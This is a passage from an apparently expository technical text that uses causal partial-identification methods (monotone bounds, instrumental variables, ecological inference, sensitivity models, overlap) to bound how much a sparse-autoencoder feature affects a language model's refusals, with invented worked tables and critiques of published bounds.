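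Manski and Pepper's more general assumption applies the same idea to another variable. Suppose an explanation reports U, and we assume that, for either state of T, the model refuses prompts with U = 1 at least as often as those with U = 0. The assumption is true in the invented table, but it doesn't narrow the range. Manski and Pepper (2008) explain in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* that it helps only where the two groups' no-assumption bounds don't already rise with U. Here they do. With T inactive, for example, the bounds are [0.12, 0.21] for U = 0 and [0.18, 0.98] for U = 1.

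### Combining response and selection

Monotone response raises the lower limit on the effect and monotone selection lowers the upper one, so together they give [0, 0.70]. Manski and Pepper show that the two assumptions together also give finite bounds when the outcome is unbounded, such as a logit, for which the range without assumptions would be infinite. For an on-off feature, the effect then lies between zero and the raw difference in average logits.

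The gain can be larger for graded features. Suppose T is off on 700 prompts, weak on 200 and strong on 100, with invented refusal rates of 0.20, 0.85 and 1.00. Without assumptions, the effect of strong T compared with T off lies in [−0.34, 0.86]. With both assumptions, it lies in [0, 0.80].

Together, the two assumptions imply that the observed refusal rate can't fall as the feature gets stronger. Readers can check this in a published record. If the model had refused 80% of prompts with strong T and 85% of those with weak T, at least one assumption would be false, unless sampling error explained the difference. Passing the check is weak support for the assumptions, because a feature with no effect would also pass if a confounder made both the feature and refusal more likely.

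### Random wordings as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment and helps reveal the treatment's effect. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2025) state three conditions in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*: an instrument must be associated with the treatment, vary at random or as if at random, and have no direct effect on the outcome (the exclusion condition). The letters sent at random in Imbens's vaccination example were an instrument.

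Suppose the researcher randomly gave half of the 1,000 requests wording A and the other half wording B. The shares below are invented, and their averages across the two wordings match the totals used so far.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| T active | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| T active and model refuses | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| T inactive and model refuses | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Bounds on refusal with T active everywhere | [0.36, 0.96] | [0.18, 0.98] |
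| Bounds on refusal with T inactive everywhere | [0.11, 0.51] | [0.17, 0.37] |

The last two rows show the no-assumption bounds for each wording. If wording affects refusal only through T, both columns bound the same two refusal rates, so each rate must lie where the two intervals in its row overlap. The overlap is [0.36, 0.96] with T active and [0.17, 0.37] with T inactive, so the effect of activating T lies between 0.36 − 0.37 = −0.01 and 0.96 − 0.17 = 0.79.

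*Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* (Swanson, Hernán and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for the width of such bounds. In this example, the width is the share with T inactive under wording A plus the share with T active under wording B, or 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. An instrument that controlled T completely would reduce the width to zero. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived bounds that can be narrower, but only when the data show that the instrument works in reverse on some cases. These shares don't show that, so the two sets of bounds are the same here.

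Adding monotone response makes a larger difference. The model refuses 0.47 of the requests in wording A and 0.35 of those in wording B. Under monotone response, activating T everywhere can't lower either rate, and deactivating it everywhere can't raise either. So E[Y(1)] is at least 0.47, E[Y(0)] is at most 0.35, and the effect is at least 0.12.

| Assumptions | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| None | [−0.17, 0.83] |
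| Monotone response | [0, 0.83] |
| Monotone selection | [−0.17, 0.70] |
| Monotone response and selection | [0, 0.70] |
| Instrument | [−0.01, 0.79] |
| Instrument and monotone response | [0.12, 0.79] |

Only the last range excludes zero. Under the exclusion condition, wording can change refusal only by changing T, so the observed change in refusal means that T affects it.

### Why a change of wording breaks the exclusion condition

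Two wordings use different tokens, so they can change the activation in many places besides the part that determines T. Hoang and colleagues cite evidence that even tiny changes to an input can alter how SAEs represent concepts. An attacker chose those changes to have that effect, so ordinary rewording may be less disruptive. But the exclusion condition requires that rewording affect refusal only through T, and U is a problem because it also affects refusal.

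Exclusion fails in the invented numbers. In the table with U restored, activating T raises the refusal rate by at most 0.366. Wording A activates T on an extra 20% of requests, which could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.2 × 0.366, or about 0.07. The rate rises by 0.12, so wording must also affect refusal by another route. The figures fit if 36% of requests mention a weapon in wording A and 24% do in wording B. The range [−0.01, 0.79] still contains the effect of 0.29, but it isn't guaranteed to when exclusion fails.

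Someone who had only the record of wording, T and refusal would not notice. Data can refute the instrument conditions but can't confirm them. If the conditions hold, the share of requests with T active and refused under one wording, plus the share with T active and answered under the other, can't exceed 1. A larger sum would mean that the refusal rate if T were active on every request differs between the wordings. Swanson and colleagues list four such sums, and the largest in the example is 0.74, so the data don't refute the conditions.

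The check sometimes detects a faulty instrument. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) applied automated software to a published study of bombing in Vietnam and found its exclusion condition incompatible with the data. The paper also re-examined a study that used random encouragement to vote as an instrument to show that voting is habit-forming. Allowing the encouragement even a slight direct effect on later voting removed the support for that conclusion. In the prompt example, a direct effect of 0.12 from the wording would reduce the lower limit from 0.12 to zero.

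Extra information about each case can narrow instrument bounds, but it never narrows the no-assumption range for the average effect. Levis and colleagues prove that, in a randomised trial, adding characteristics measured beforehand never widens the Balke–Pearl bounds and may narrow them. In a deliberately extreme simulation, adding them turned a wide range that included zero into a narrow one that did not. The other reported features, W, do not count as characteristics measured beforehand, because the network computes them after reading the wording. The topic of the underlying request would count if the researcher had fixed it before choosing the wording.

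### What someone can test

Access to the network makes most of these assumptions testable, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt under different conditions.

| Assumption | With the published record only | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone response | No test | Run each prompt with T on and off, and look for reversals |
| Monotone selection | No test | Set T to the same state everywhere, and compare prompts that normally activate it with the rest |
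| Response and selection together | Check that refusal doesn't fall as T gets stronger | Test each as above |
| Random assignment of wording | Trust the researcher's account | The researcher carries it out |
| Exclusion | Check the four sums, which can only refute it | Hold T fixed, change the wording, and see whether refusal changes |

A researcher can also run the network on both wordings of every request and count the cases where the instrument works in reverse. Medical researchers can't do this, because each patient is either encouraged or not.

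Tests that set T do so by editing the network in a particular way, so they test the assumption only for that edit. For example, Hoang and colleagues' comparison starts from the SAE's reconstruction, so both runs leave out the SAE's error term, which is part of U. Monotone response could hold in those runs but fail in the original network.

Testing monotone response on a prompt also reveals its missing outcome, so the assumption is no longer needed there. It remains useful for prompts that nobody has run. Suppose a team tests a random 100 of the 1,000 prompts and finds three reversals, where T lowers refusal. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of reversals is then about 8%, which supports a range of [−0.08, 0.83] for the whole set. The same 100 prompts would also give a direct estimate of the average effect, which would usually be more informative. For a different population of prompts,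 a reader would have to assume that reversals are equally rare.

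## What is gained by knowing something about the missing confounders?

None of the assumptions so far uses data on U, the discarded part of the activation. The publisher of an explanation might release limited data on U, such as how often each discarded feature is active, but not on which prompts. Medical researchers face the same situation when a study records some confounders and they know others only from population statistics.

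### An optimisation problem

Li and Pearl (2021), in *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data*, assume that W and U together contain every confounder. The study records W along with T and Y, but only the overall frequencies of U are available. The adjustment formula then gives the outcome rate with T active everywhere as

P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) = Σ a·b/c, summed over every combination of w and u.

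Here b is the share of all cases with that combination, c is the share that also have T = 1, and a is the share that have both T = 1 and Y = 1. So a/c is the outcome rate among the group's active cases, and b is the group's weight. Without a joint record of U, nobody knows a, b or c, so a computer searches for the values that minimize or maximize the sum, subject to three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What it enforces |
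|---|---|
| Added over u, a gives P(T=1, Y=1, w), b gives P(w) and c gives P(T=1, w) | The values agree with the published record |
| b ≥ c ≥ a | Each group contains the next |
| b is at most the smaller of P(w) and P(u), and at least P(w) + P(u) − 1; similar limits hold for a and c | Two groups can't overlap by more than the smaller one, and must overlap if together they exceed the whole |

Li and Pearl's example is an invented study of 700 patients, in which 192 took a drug and 158 of those recovered. The study records blood type but not age, and the researchers know only that 85.43% of people in the region are under 70. Without using age or blood type, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug lies between 0.2257 and 0.9514. Li and Pearl report that their method narrows this to between 0.4728 and 0.9514. The true rate, calculated from the full table with ages, is 0.7518. In 1,000 randomly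 generated distributions with two-valued confounders, the method reduced the average width of the bounds from 0.487 to 0.383.

The lower limit of 0.4728 needs a correction. The published constraints omit the requirement that b, summed over w, equal the known frequency P(u), and the solver can stop at a local minimum. The true minimum is about 0.450 under the published constraints and about 0.478 once the missing constraint is added. The reported limit is valid only because the two errors partly cancel.

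### When frequencies help

In the drug example, only the lower limit moved. The original lower limit of 0.2257 can be reached only if everyone who went without the drug would have failed to recover on it. Age could produce this pattern only if one age group contained all 158 people who took the drug and recovered, and no one who went without it. The few takers outside that group would then all be people who did not recover, and the adjustment formula would treat them as typical of everyone else outside it. Such a group must have between 158 and 192 members, but 102 patients are over 70 and 598 are under. The upper limit requires a group that contains all 34 takers who did not recover and no one who went without the drug. The 102 older patients could form that group, because it can have anywhere from 34 to 192 members.

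In general, knowing the frequencies of U's values can't raise the lower limit if some set of those values has a total frequency between P(T=1, Y=1) and P(T=1). It can't reduce the upper limit if some set has a total frequency between P(T=1, Y=0) and P(T=1).

In the invented example of 1,000 prompts, U = 1 on 30% of them and T is active on 30%. These frequencies and the record of T and refusal don't rule out that U almost coincides with T. Suppose U = 1 on 299 of the 300 prompts with T active and on one of the other 700. If the model complied on the one active prompt with U = 0 and refused the one inactive prompt with U = 1, the adjustment formula gives an effect of −0.168. If it refused the first and complied on the second, the formula gives 0.830. To two decimal places, the range is still [−0.17, 0.83], even assuming that U is the only confounder.

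The frequency of U would be informative if U were much rarer. If U = 1 on only 5% of prompts, the range would be about [0.65, 0.78], because so few prompts can't account for most of the difference in refusal rates. Li and Pearl also observed in their experiments that the range shrinks nearly to a point when a value's frequency is close to 0 or 1. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* derives bounds from a related assumption, a cap on the confounder's entropy.

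This is less encouraging for SAE features. Many of them are rare, but an explanation discards many of them. Ten discarded features, each active on a different 3% of the prompts, would together cover 30%. They could jointly coincide with T, and the range would again be [−0.17, 0.83].

### Compressing a large confounder

Li and Pearl also use the method to discard information deliberately, which makes it the closest statistical analogue of a feature bottleneck. Suppose a recorded confounder has 256 values. A common rule of thumb requires 30 cases for every combination of confounder, treatment and outcome, so a study would need 30,720 cases to adjust for it. Li and Pearl arrange the 256 values in a 16-by-16 grid and call the row W and the column U. They keep the joint record of W, treatment and outcome, but only the frequencies of U. The same rule then requires 1,920 cases.

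In one random example, the true rate was 0.5527 and the computed range was 0.4595 to 0.7012. Over 100 random distributions, the computed range had an average width of 0.0676, compared with 0.5102 for the no-assumption bounds. If this were right, an explanation could discard most of a confounder with little loss.

But an average width of 0.0676 can't be right. In these simulations, about half of the cases are treated, and about a quarter are treated and have the outcome. Each of the 16 values of U has a frequency of roughly 6%, so the frequencies of some set of values will almost always add up to between a quarter and a half. By the rule above, knowing the frequencies then can't change the lower limit, and the same argument applies to the upper limit. The correct ranges are therefore about as wide as the no-assumption bounds. The solver is the likely cause of the error, because it makes a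 range too narrow whenever it stops before reaching the true minimum or maximum. Li and Pearl acknowledge that the quality of their bounds depends on the solver and that they used a simple one from 1988.

The remainder of a real activation has far more than 16 values, most of them very rare. We can choose a set of them with almost any total frequency, so even knowing the frequency of every value would not narrow the no-assumption range. A useful summary of U has to include how U relates to T or to the behaviour.

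### Combining two incomplete records

Suppose one team publishes how T relates to refusal, and another publishes how T relates to U on the same kind of prompts, but neither has recorded all three together. Cross and Manski (2000), in *Regressions, Short and Long*, studied this problem, which political scientists call ecological inference. Election records show how each district voted and census records show who lives there, but researchers want to know how each group voted. Cross and Manski derived a sharp bound on all the groups' averages together, and used it to ask how the 1996 US presidential election might have gone if the population's demographic make-up had been different. They could calculate the bound exactly for outcomes with finitely many values, and Molinari and Peski (2006), in *Generalization of a Result on "Regressions, Short and Long"*, extended the exact calculation to other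 outcomes.

For a yes-or-no outcome the bound has a simple form, which Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, applies to patients. Let r be the outcome rate in a group and s the share of the group with U = 1. The rate among those with U = 1 then lies between

(r − (1 − s))/s and r/s,

with any value below 0 replaced by 0 and any value above 1 by 1. A risk calculator for breast cancer gives certain 40-year-old women a lifetime risk of 0.090, and surveys suggest that 3.4% of women drink heavily. The risk for women who do not drink heavily must be between 0.058 and 0.093, but the risk for heavy drinkers could be anything from 0 to 1. An average reveals a lot about a large subgroup and little about a small one.

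In the invented table, U = 1 on 240 of the 300 prompts with T active, so s = 0.8 and r = 0.90. The refusal rate with T active everywhere is lowest if the model refused all 240 of those prompts. Its other 30 refusals then fall among the 60 active prompts with U = 0, which gives a rate of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The rate with T inactive everywhere is highest if the model refused all 60 inactive prompts with U = 1, and therefore 80 of the 640 with U = 0, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.125 ≈ 0.39. The effect is therefore at least 0.26, and the same calculation with the opposite extremes gives an upper bound of 0.81.

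So if U is the only confounder, the two records show that the feature promotes refusal, even though nobody has recorded U and refusal on the same prompt. In the next table, U = 1 on 30% of all prompts, and only the number of those prompts with T active varies.

| Share of T-active prompts with U = 1 | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| 30% (U unrelated to T) | 0.70 exactly |
| 50% | [0.58, 0.76] |
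| 80% (the invented table) | [0.26, 0.81] |
| 90% | [−0.11, 0.82] |
| Almost 100% | [−0.17, 0.83] |

U is equally frequent in every row, yet the range varies from a single number to the full no-assumption width. A publisher who can release only one more fact about a discarded feature should therefore report how often it is active together with T, rather than how often it is active overall.

The two records can also refute the hypothesis that T has no effect among prompts with the same U. If the hypothesis were true, the refusal rate for each value of U would be the same whether or not T was active. Solving for those two rates gives about 0.12 for U = 0 and 1.10 for U = 1, but a rate cannot exceed 1. Manski gives a similar case. If life expectancy at 50 depended on blood pressure and not on race, published US figures for black and white men would imply 41.0 more years for men with normal blood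 pressure and 7.3 for men with high blood pressure. Both values lie outside the bounds that the same figures imply without that assumption.

Weak assumptions about U become more useful here. Manski suggests asking clinicians for limits on how much a risk can vary. For example, if heavy drinking does not lower the risk of breast cancer, and the risk for other women is at least 0.08, the risk for heavy drinkers is at most 0.37. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) develops assumptions that specify only the direction of an association. For the prompts, we might assume that the model refuses at least as often when U = 1 as when U = 0, for either state of T. That assumption did not narrow the no-assumption range, but here it narrows [0.26, 0.81] to [0.26, 0.70].

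### Is the midpoint a good estimate?

Li and Pearl recommend the midpoint of the range as an estimate of the causal quantity. In the drug example it is 0.7121, about 5% below the true rate, and in their simulations the midpoints were usually close to the truth. The midpoint is guaranteed to minimise the largest possible error, but nothing in the data suggests that the true value lies near the middle of the range.

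The simulations are weak evidence because the midpoint's accuracy depends on how the team generated the distributions. They drew the probabilities at random, and Li and Pearl themselves explain that, with a many-valued confounder, such draws tend to give causal quantities near 0.5. The midpoint of the no-assumption bounds is also often near 0.5. The dependencies in a neural network come from training, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble random draws.

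In the prompt example, the midpoint of [−0.17, 0.83] is 0.33, close to the true effect of 0.29. But a network with the same record and U unrelated to T has the same midpoint and an effect of 0.70. Adding the second record in the prompt example narrows the range to [0.26, 0.81] but moves the midpoint to 0.54, much further from 0.29.

### Automated and learned bounds

Deriving such ranges by hand becomes impractical with several features, records and assumptions. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, give a general method that starts from a causal diagram, in which the user draws arrows to show which variables may influence which. If the observed variables have finitely many values, the hidden ones can be replaced by variables that do too, as in Ilse and colleagues' reduction, and here the replacement also preserves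 counterfactual quantities. For a confounded on-off feature and a yes-or-no outcome, eight hidden values are enough, one for each combination of the feature's two states and the four ways the outcome could respond to it. The bounds are then the minimum and maximum of a polynomial. They are provably sharp, but calculating them can take exponentially long, so Zhang and colleagues also approximate them by random sampling.

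The autobounds software, which Cooper and colleagues extended in 2026, sorts cases into types by how each variable would respond to the others, then searches over the possible sizes of those types. Its branch-and-bound search divides the possibilities into regions and discards a region only after showing that it can't contain a more extreme answer. This avoids the problem that affected Li and Pearl's solver. The new version handles continuous outcomes by sorting them into finer and finer bins, and it shrinks the part of the interval due to sampling error by a factor of 3.8 to 7.1. The number of types still grows very quickly with the number of variables, which limits how many features an analysis can include.

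Records from different sources can enter such a calculation as separate constraints. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) uses them to bound the probability that a treatment was both necessary and sufficient for an outcome. One data set might contain a first covariate and another a second, with no joint record of the two, and combining the data sets gives tighter bounds than using either alone. The method requires covariates that the treatment does not influence, and it also uses experimental results for each covariate group. In its basic form the problem is linear, so any local minimum a solver finds is also the global minimum.

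Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a neural network to produce the bounds directly. They generate random causal models, simulate a data set from each, and train the network to predict the causal quantity from the data. The network outputs a distribution over possible answers, and its ends serve as the bounds. On data sets of 400 cases, the network's ranges had an average width of 0.63, the same as those from Zhang and colleagues' sampling method, and it took 25 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. They have tested it only on two yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas already exist. With enough data, the ends of the distribution should converge to the true bounds. Its shape between those ends will still depend on which causal models were generated for training, so its peak is no more reliable an estimate than the midpoint.

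## Can the information lost in the features be measured and turned into bounds?

In the prompt example, the most useful partial fact about U was how often it is active together with T. A real remainder has thousands of dimensions, too many for a full table of its joint frequencies with T. But a publisher who has the full activations could measure how much the discarded information changes the odds that T is active, and release that one number. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) develops a method of this kind for data such as medical records.

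They start from a common way of estimating a treatment's effect on patients with a given history. A neural network compresses the history X into a short vector Φ(X), called a representation, and then predicts the outcome from Φ(X) with and without the treatment. The compression makes the estimates less noisy when there are few patients. The method assumes that X contains every confounder, but Φ(X) may have lost some of them. In an explanation of a network, X corresponds to the activation H, the treatment to T, and Φ(X) to the other reported features, W.

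### Averaging and bias

Melnychuk and colleagues call a representation Φ valid if two equalities hold. First, the treatment effect for patients with history x must equal the average effect among all patients with the same Φ(x). Second, that average effect must equal the difference in observed outcomes between treated and untreated patients with that Φ(x). They call a failure of the first equality a loss of heterogeneity and a failure of the second representation-induced confounding bias.

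Both occur in the invented table with U restored. The feature's effect is 0.10 on prompts with U = 1 and 0.366 on the rest, so the average of 0.29 is right for the 1,000 prompts together but for neither group. This loss of heterogeneity doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the average. The confounding bias is the gap between 0.29 and the 0.70 estimated from the record without U.

Which problem arises depends on what the lost information influences:

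| Lost information | Influences T | Influences refusal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | No | None |
| Instrument | Yes | Only through T | None |
| Outcome predictor | No | Yes | Loss of heterogeneity |
| Confounder | Yes | Yes | Loss of heterogeneity and bias |

A representation Φ(X) loses no information if X can be recovered from it. The theory behind these methods requires this property, but few of them enforce it. Many add a balancing penalty, which makes treated and untreated patients look alike in Φ(X). Balancing removes instruments, but too strong a penalty also removes confounders.

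Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, give an exact formula for the bias, which they apply to text and images as controls:

true effect − estimated effect = E[(g* − g)(α* − α)].

Here g is the expected outcome given the treatment and the representation. The balancing weight α is 1/P(T=1) for a treated case and −1/P(T=0) for an untreated one, with both probabilities conditional on the representation. The starred versions use the full information. In the prompt example, the formula gives:

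| Group | Share of prompts | g* − g | α* − α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T active, U = 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | −2.1 | −0.05 |
| T active, U = 0 | 0.06 | −0.40 | 8.3 | −0.20 |
| T inactive, U = 1 | 0.06 | 0.70 | −3.6 | −0.15 |
| T inactive, U = 0 | 0.64 | −0.07 | 0.3 | −0.01 |

The contributions add up to −0.41, which is 0.29 − 0.70. Almost half of the bias comes from 60 prompts. They are the only prompts that show what the model does when T is active and no weapon is mentioned, so their weight should be 11.7 instead of 3.3.

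Because the two errors multiply, a representation that preserves either the outcome or the treatment probability causes no bias, even if it loses almost everything else. The bias can't exceed the product of the errors' typical (root-mean-square) sizes. In the example these are 0.21 and 2.46, so the bias is at most 0.52 and the effect is at least 0.18. A publisher who released those two numbers would therefore show that the feature promotes refusal. But to compute them, the publisher would have to learn both the outcome and the treatment probability from the full data, which Aradillas Fernández and colleagues call "the task the representation was meant to avoid". They suggest that analysts instead judge which sizes are plausible, for example by deleting a known part of the data, such as the images, and measuring the resulting errors.

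### The marginal sensitivity model

Melnychuk and colleagues use only the treatment probability. Their bounds come from the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let p be the probability of treatment given the representation and p(x) the probability given the full record. The model assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ in either direction:

1/Γ ≤ [p(x)/(1 − p(x))] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ.

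If Γ = 1, the lost information doesn't help predict who receives the treatment once the representation is known, so losing it can't cause confounding. A large Γ allows strong confounding but doesn't prove it, because the lost information might be an instrument. If it is, the bounds are wider than necessary. Distinguishing a confounder from an instrument would require learning how the outcome depends on X, and the representation is of little use if that can be done reliably.

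In most applications the confounders are unrecorded, so researchers have to guess Γ from their knowledge of the subject. Here the confounders are in X and are missing only from the representation, so researchers can estimate both probabilities and calculate the ratio.

Γ limits the missing outcomes directly. Among the cases whose outcome under treatment is missing, any given outcome can be at most Γ times as common as among the treated cases with the same representation, and at least 1/Γ times as common. Marmarelis, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembled Prediction Intervals for Causal Outcomes Under Hidden Confounding*, write this as a pair of limits on the weight of each observed case:

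smallest weight = p + (1 − p)/Γ, largest weight = p + Γ(1 − p).

The first term, p, represents the observed cases, and the second represents the missing ones. The average outcome is lowest when the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) of the observed outcomes get the largest weight and the rest get the smallest. It is highest when the highest 1/(1 + Γ) get the largest weight instead. For the average outcome without treatment, p is the probability of no treatment. The lower bound on the effect is the lowest average with treatment minus the highest average without it, and the upper bound is the highest average with treatment minus the lowest without it.

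### From a trained network to bounds

The method has three stages. Stage 0 trains any existing network of the kind described, which supplies Φ. Stage 1 trains two more networks to predict the treatment, one from X and one from Φ(X), and the ratio of their odds gives Γ. The limit has to hold for every history that shares a representation, so the method takes the largest ratio among training cases whose representations lie within a small distance δ of each other. Stage 1 also trains a model of the full outcome distribution, because the weights depend on how the outcomes rank. Stage 2 draws outcomes from that model, sorts them and applies the weights.

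If δ is too small, the bounds can be too narrow. A case may have no neighbours, and Γ is then estimated from one history when others with the same representation could have more extreme odds. This seems a real risk in Melnychuk and colleagues' largest representations, which have 78 dimensions, with δ = 0.0005. They say that a badly chosen δ only makes the bounds more cautious, but that is true only when δ is too large.

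They tested the method on simulated outcomes, where the better choice for each case is known. The ordinary policy treats whenever the estimated effect is positive. The policy based on the bounds treats if the whole range is above zero, withholds treatment if it is entirely below zero, and otherwise defers the decision. The error rate is the share of non-deferred decisions that differ from the best choice for the individual. The bounds reduced the error rate in 93 of the 100 combinations tested, which covered ten variants of the underlying network, three data sets and several representation sizes. The table shows some of the results for TARNet, the simplest variant, and for a variant of CFR with strong balancing.

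| Data | Network | Size of representation | Error without bounds | Error with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 covariates | TARNet | 1 | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Synthetic, 2 covariates | TARNet | 2 | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Infant health, 25 covariates | TARNet | 5 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Digit images, 785 covariates | TARNet | 7 | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Infant health, 25 covariates | CFR | 20 | 2.4% | 8.7% |
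| Digit images, 785 covariates | CFR | 7 | 16.0% | 35.3% |

The bounds made decisions worse in seven combinations, and five of those used this strongly balanced CFR. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute the worse decisions on the infant-health data to excessive balancing and the small sample of 672 training cases. The worst result came from the digit data, which has 60,000 training images, so a small sample can't explain it. *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (2025) suggests that balancing is risky because it squeezes together the regions where nearly every case receives the same treatment. This works well only if the effect varies little within those regions.

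The 93 improvements are weaker evidence for the bounds than they seem, because a policy that may skip hard cases should make fewer errors on the rest even if its bounds are poor. A better test would compare it with a policy that defers the same number of cases, choosing those whose estimated effects are closest to zero. The error rate also depends on each individual's effect, while the bounds concern the average effect among cases with the same representation, so a correct bound can lead to a wrong decision. Melnychuk and colleagues could not directly check how often the bounds contained the true value, because the true effect for a given representation was too hard to compute.

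### The prompt example

In the invented table, the overall odds that T is active are 300 to 700, or 3/7. Among prompts with U = 1, the odds are 240 to 60, or 4, which is higher than the overall odds by a factor of 4 ÷ (3/7) ≈ 9.3. Among prompts with U = 0, the odds are 60 to 640, which is lower by a factor of about 4.6. Γ is the larger of the two factors, about 9.3.

With T active, the model refuses 90% of the 300 prompts and complies with 10%. If T were active on the other 700, the model would refuse at least 0.90/9.3 ≈ 0.10 of them. It would also comply with at least 0.10/9.3 ≈ 0.01 of them, so it would refuse at most 0.99. The refusal rate with T active everywhere therefore lies between 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.34 and 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96. By the same reasoning, if T were inactive on the 300 prompts, the model would refuse between 0.02 and 0.91 of them, so the refusal rate with T inactive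 everywhere lies between about 0.15 and 0.41. The effect lies between −0.08 and 0.82.

That is only slightly narrower than the no-assumption range. The next table shows the range for other values of Γ, given the same record of T and refusal.

| Γ | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 exactly |
| 3 | [0.44, 0.79] |
| 5 | [0.23, 0.80] |
| 8 | [0.00, 0.81] |
| 9.3 | [−0.08, 0.82] |
| 100 | [−0.16, 0.83] |
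| No limit | [−0.17, 0.83] |

The sign of the effect is certain only if Γ is below 8. But the joint frequencies of T and U, from which we calculated Γ, gave a range of [0.26, 0.81] when combined with the same record. Γ loses information because it applies the larger factor in both directions. If a publisher reported both limits, a factor of 9.3 for a rise in the odds and 4.6 for a fall, the range would again be [0.26, 0.81].

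### Why Γ becomes infinite inside a network

This calculation works because U does not fully determine T, which is active on 80% of the prompts with U = 1 and on 9% of those with U = 0. Statisticians call this condition overlap, meaning that every kind of case occurs both with and without the treatment. Overlap is often plausible in medicine, where two patients with identical records may see different doctors and so get different treatments. Melnychuk and colleagues assume it for X.

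They do not apply their method to a network's own features, and no other published work seems to either, so the following step is an extrapolation. T is a function of the full activation H, so the probability of T given H is either 1 or 0. The odds are then infinite or zero, and no finite Γ satisfies the model. The missing refusal rates can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives the range [−0.17, 0.83] again. Sampling output tokens does not make T random given H, because the network draws each token only after it has computed H.

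The product formula for the bias fails for the same reason. Its balancing weights divide by the probability of each state of T given H, and one of those probabilities is zero.

A team that ran Stage 1 on real activations might not notice the failure, because a trained classifier rarely outputs a probability of exactly 1. If its highest output were 0.95, the estimate of Γ in the prompt example would be about 44. With longer training, the highest output might be 0.999 and the estimate about 2,300. Both estimates would depend on how the classifier was trained, so neither would measure how much confounding the explanation has left out.

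### Using less than the whole activation

One way to restore overlap is to compare prompts that share a coarser summary of H, such as the activation with the feature's own direction removed. The invented U is one such summary. Such a summary must not determine T, and everything it omits must affect refusal only through T.

The first condition is hard to meet with many dimensions. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines strict overlap, which requires the probability of treatment to stay between some η and 1 − η for every case. Each added covariate can make the treatment easier to predict. If half the cases receive the treatment and η = 0.1, the covariates together can supply at most about 2.5 bits of information for telling treated cases from untreated ones. With 2,000 covariates, each can add at most about 0.001 bits,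 on average, to what the ones before it supply. Removing T's own direction from an activation leaves every other feature that tends to be active with T, and together those features may still predict T almost perfectly.

A publisher can check this by training a classifier to predict T from the summary. Under strict overlap, no classifier can have an accuracy above 1 − η. If one reaches 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the prompts can have a probability of T between 0.1 and 0.9. Researchers often drop the cases outside such limits, but here they would discard at least 90% of the prompts and estimate the effect for an unusual minority. If they used the full activation instead of the summary, they would have to discard every prompt.

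The second condition is stronger than it first appears because H determines T. If two prompts have the same summary but different values of T, they must differ in some omitted part of H. That part has to be an instrument inside the activation, so it must satisfy the exclusion condition. The invented table meets this condition by construction. Something other than the mention of a weapon makes T active on 240 of the 300 prompts with U = 1 and inactive on the other 60, and it must not affect refusal except through T.

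### What researchers do with text

Social scientists have the same problem when they study how a property of a text affects its readers. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply. The text contains the confounders, such as topic, but it also determines whether the email is polite. To solve this, they assume that one part of the text reflects only politeness and can be ignored, while the rest contains all the confounders and does not determine politeness. They also assume that readers always perceive the tone the writer intended.

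A language model then predicts two outcomes for each text, one as if it were polite and one as if it were rude. Under the method's assumptions, adjusting for these two predictions is enough to estimate the effect of politeness, and researchers can check that the predictions don't fully determine whether a text is polite. The estimate is narrower than the average effect because it covers only polite texts and leaves out any influence through parts of the text that depend on both tone and topic.

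Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated sales outcomes. Its average error was between 0.002 and 0.114 across eight settings, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that used only the predicted outcomes. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, while the simpler method's almost never did. In real data from a US consumer agency, the probability of a timely response was 0.038 lower for polite complaints, but after adjustment, politeness raised the probability by 0.20.

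To apply this to features, we would need a fitted model to predict what refusal would be if T were active, for activations in which T is inactive. No ordinary run contains such a case, so the prediction would depend on how the fitted model extrapolates.

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) delete the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in a product review, and learn a representation from the remaining text. This provably preserves overlap if that text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders carry. Erasing everything that predicts the treatment would also erase the confounders, since they predict it too. In the prompt example, the best classifier that sees only U gets T wrong on 120 of the 1,000 prompts, but with real data nobody knows this number. A summary contains more than the confounder if the best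 classifier that sees only the summary makes fewer errors than this, and has lost some of the confounder if that classifier makes more.

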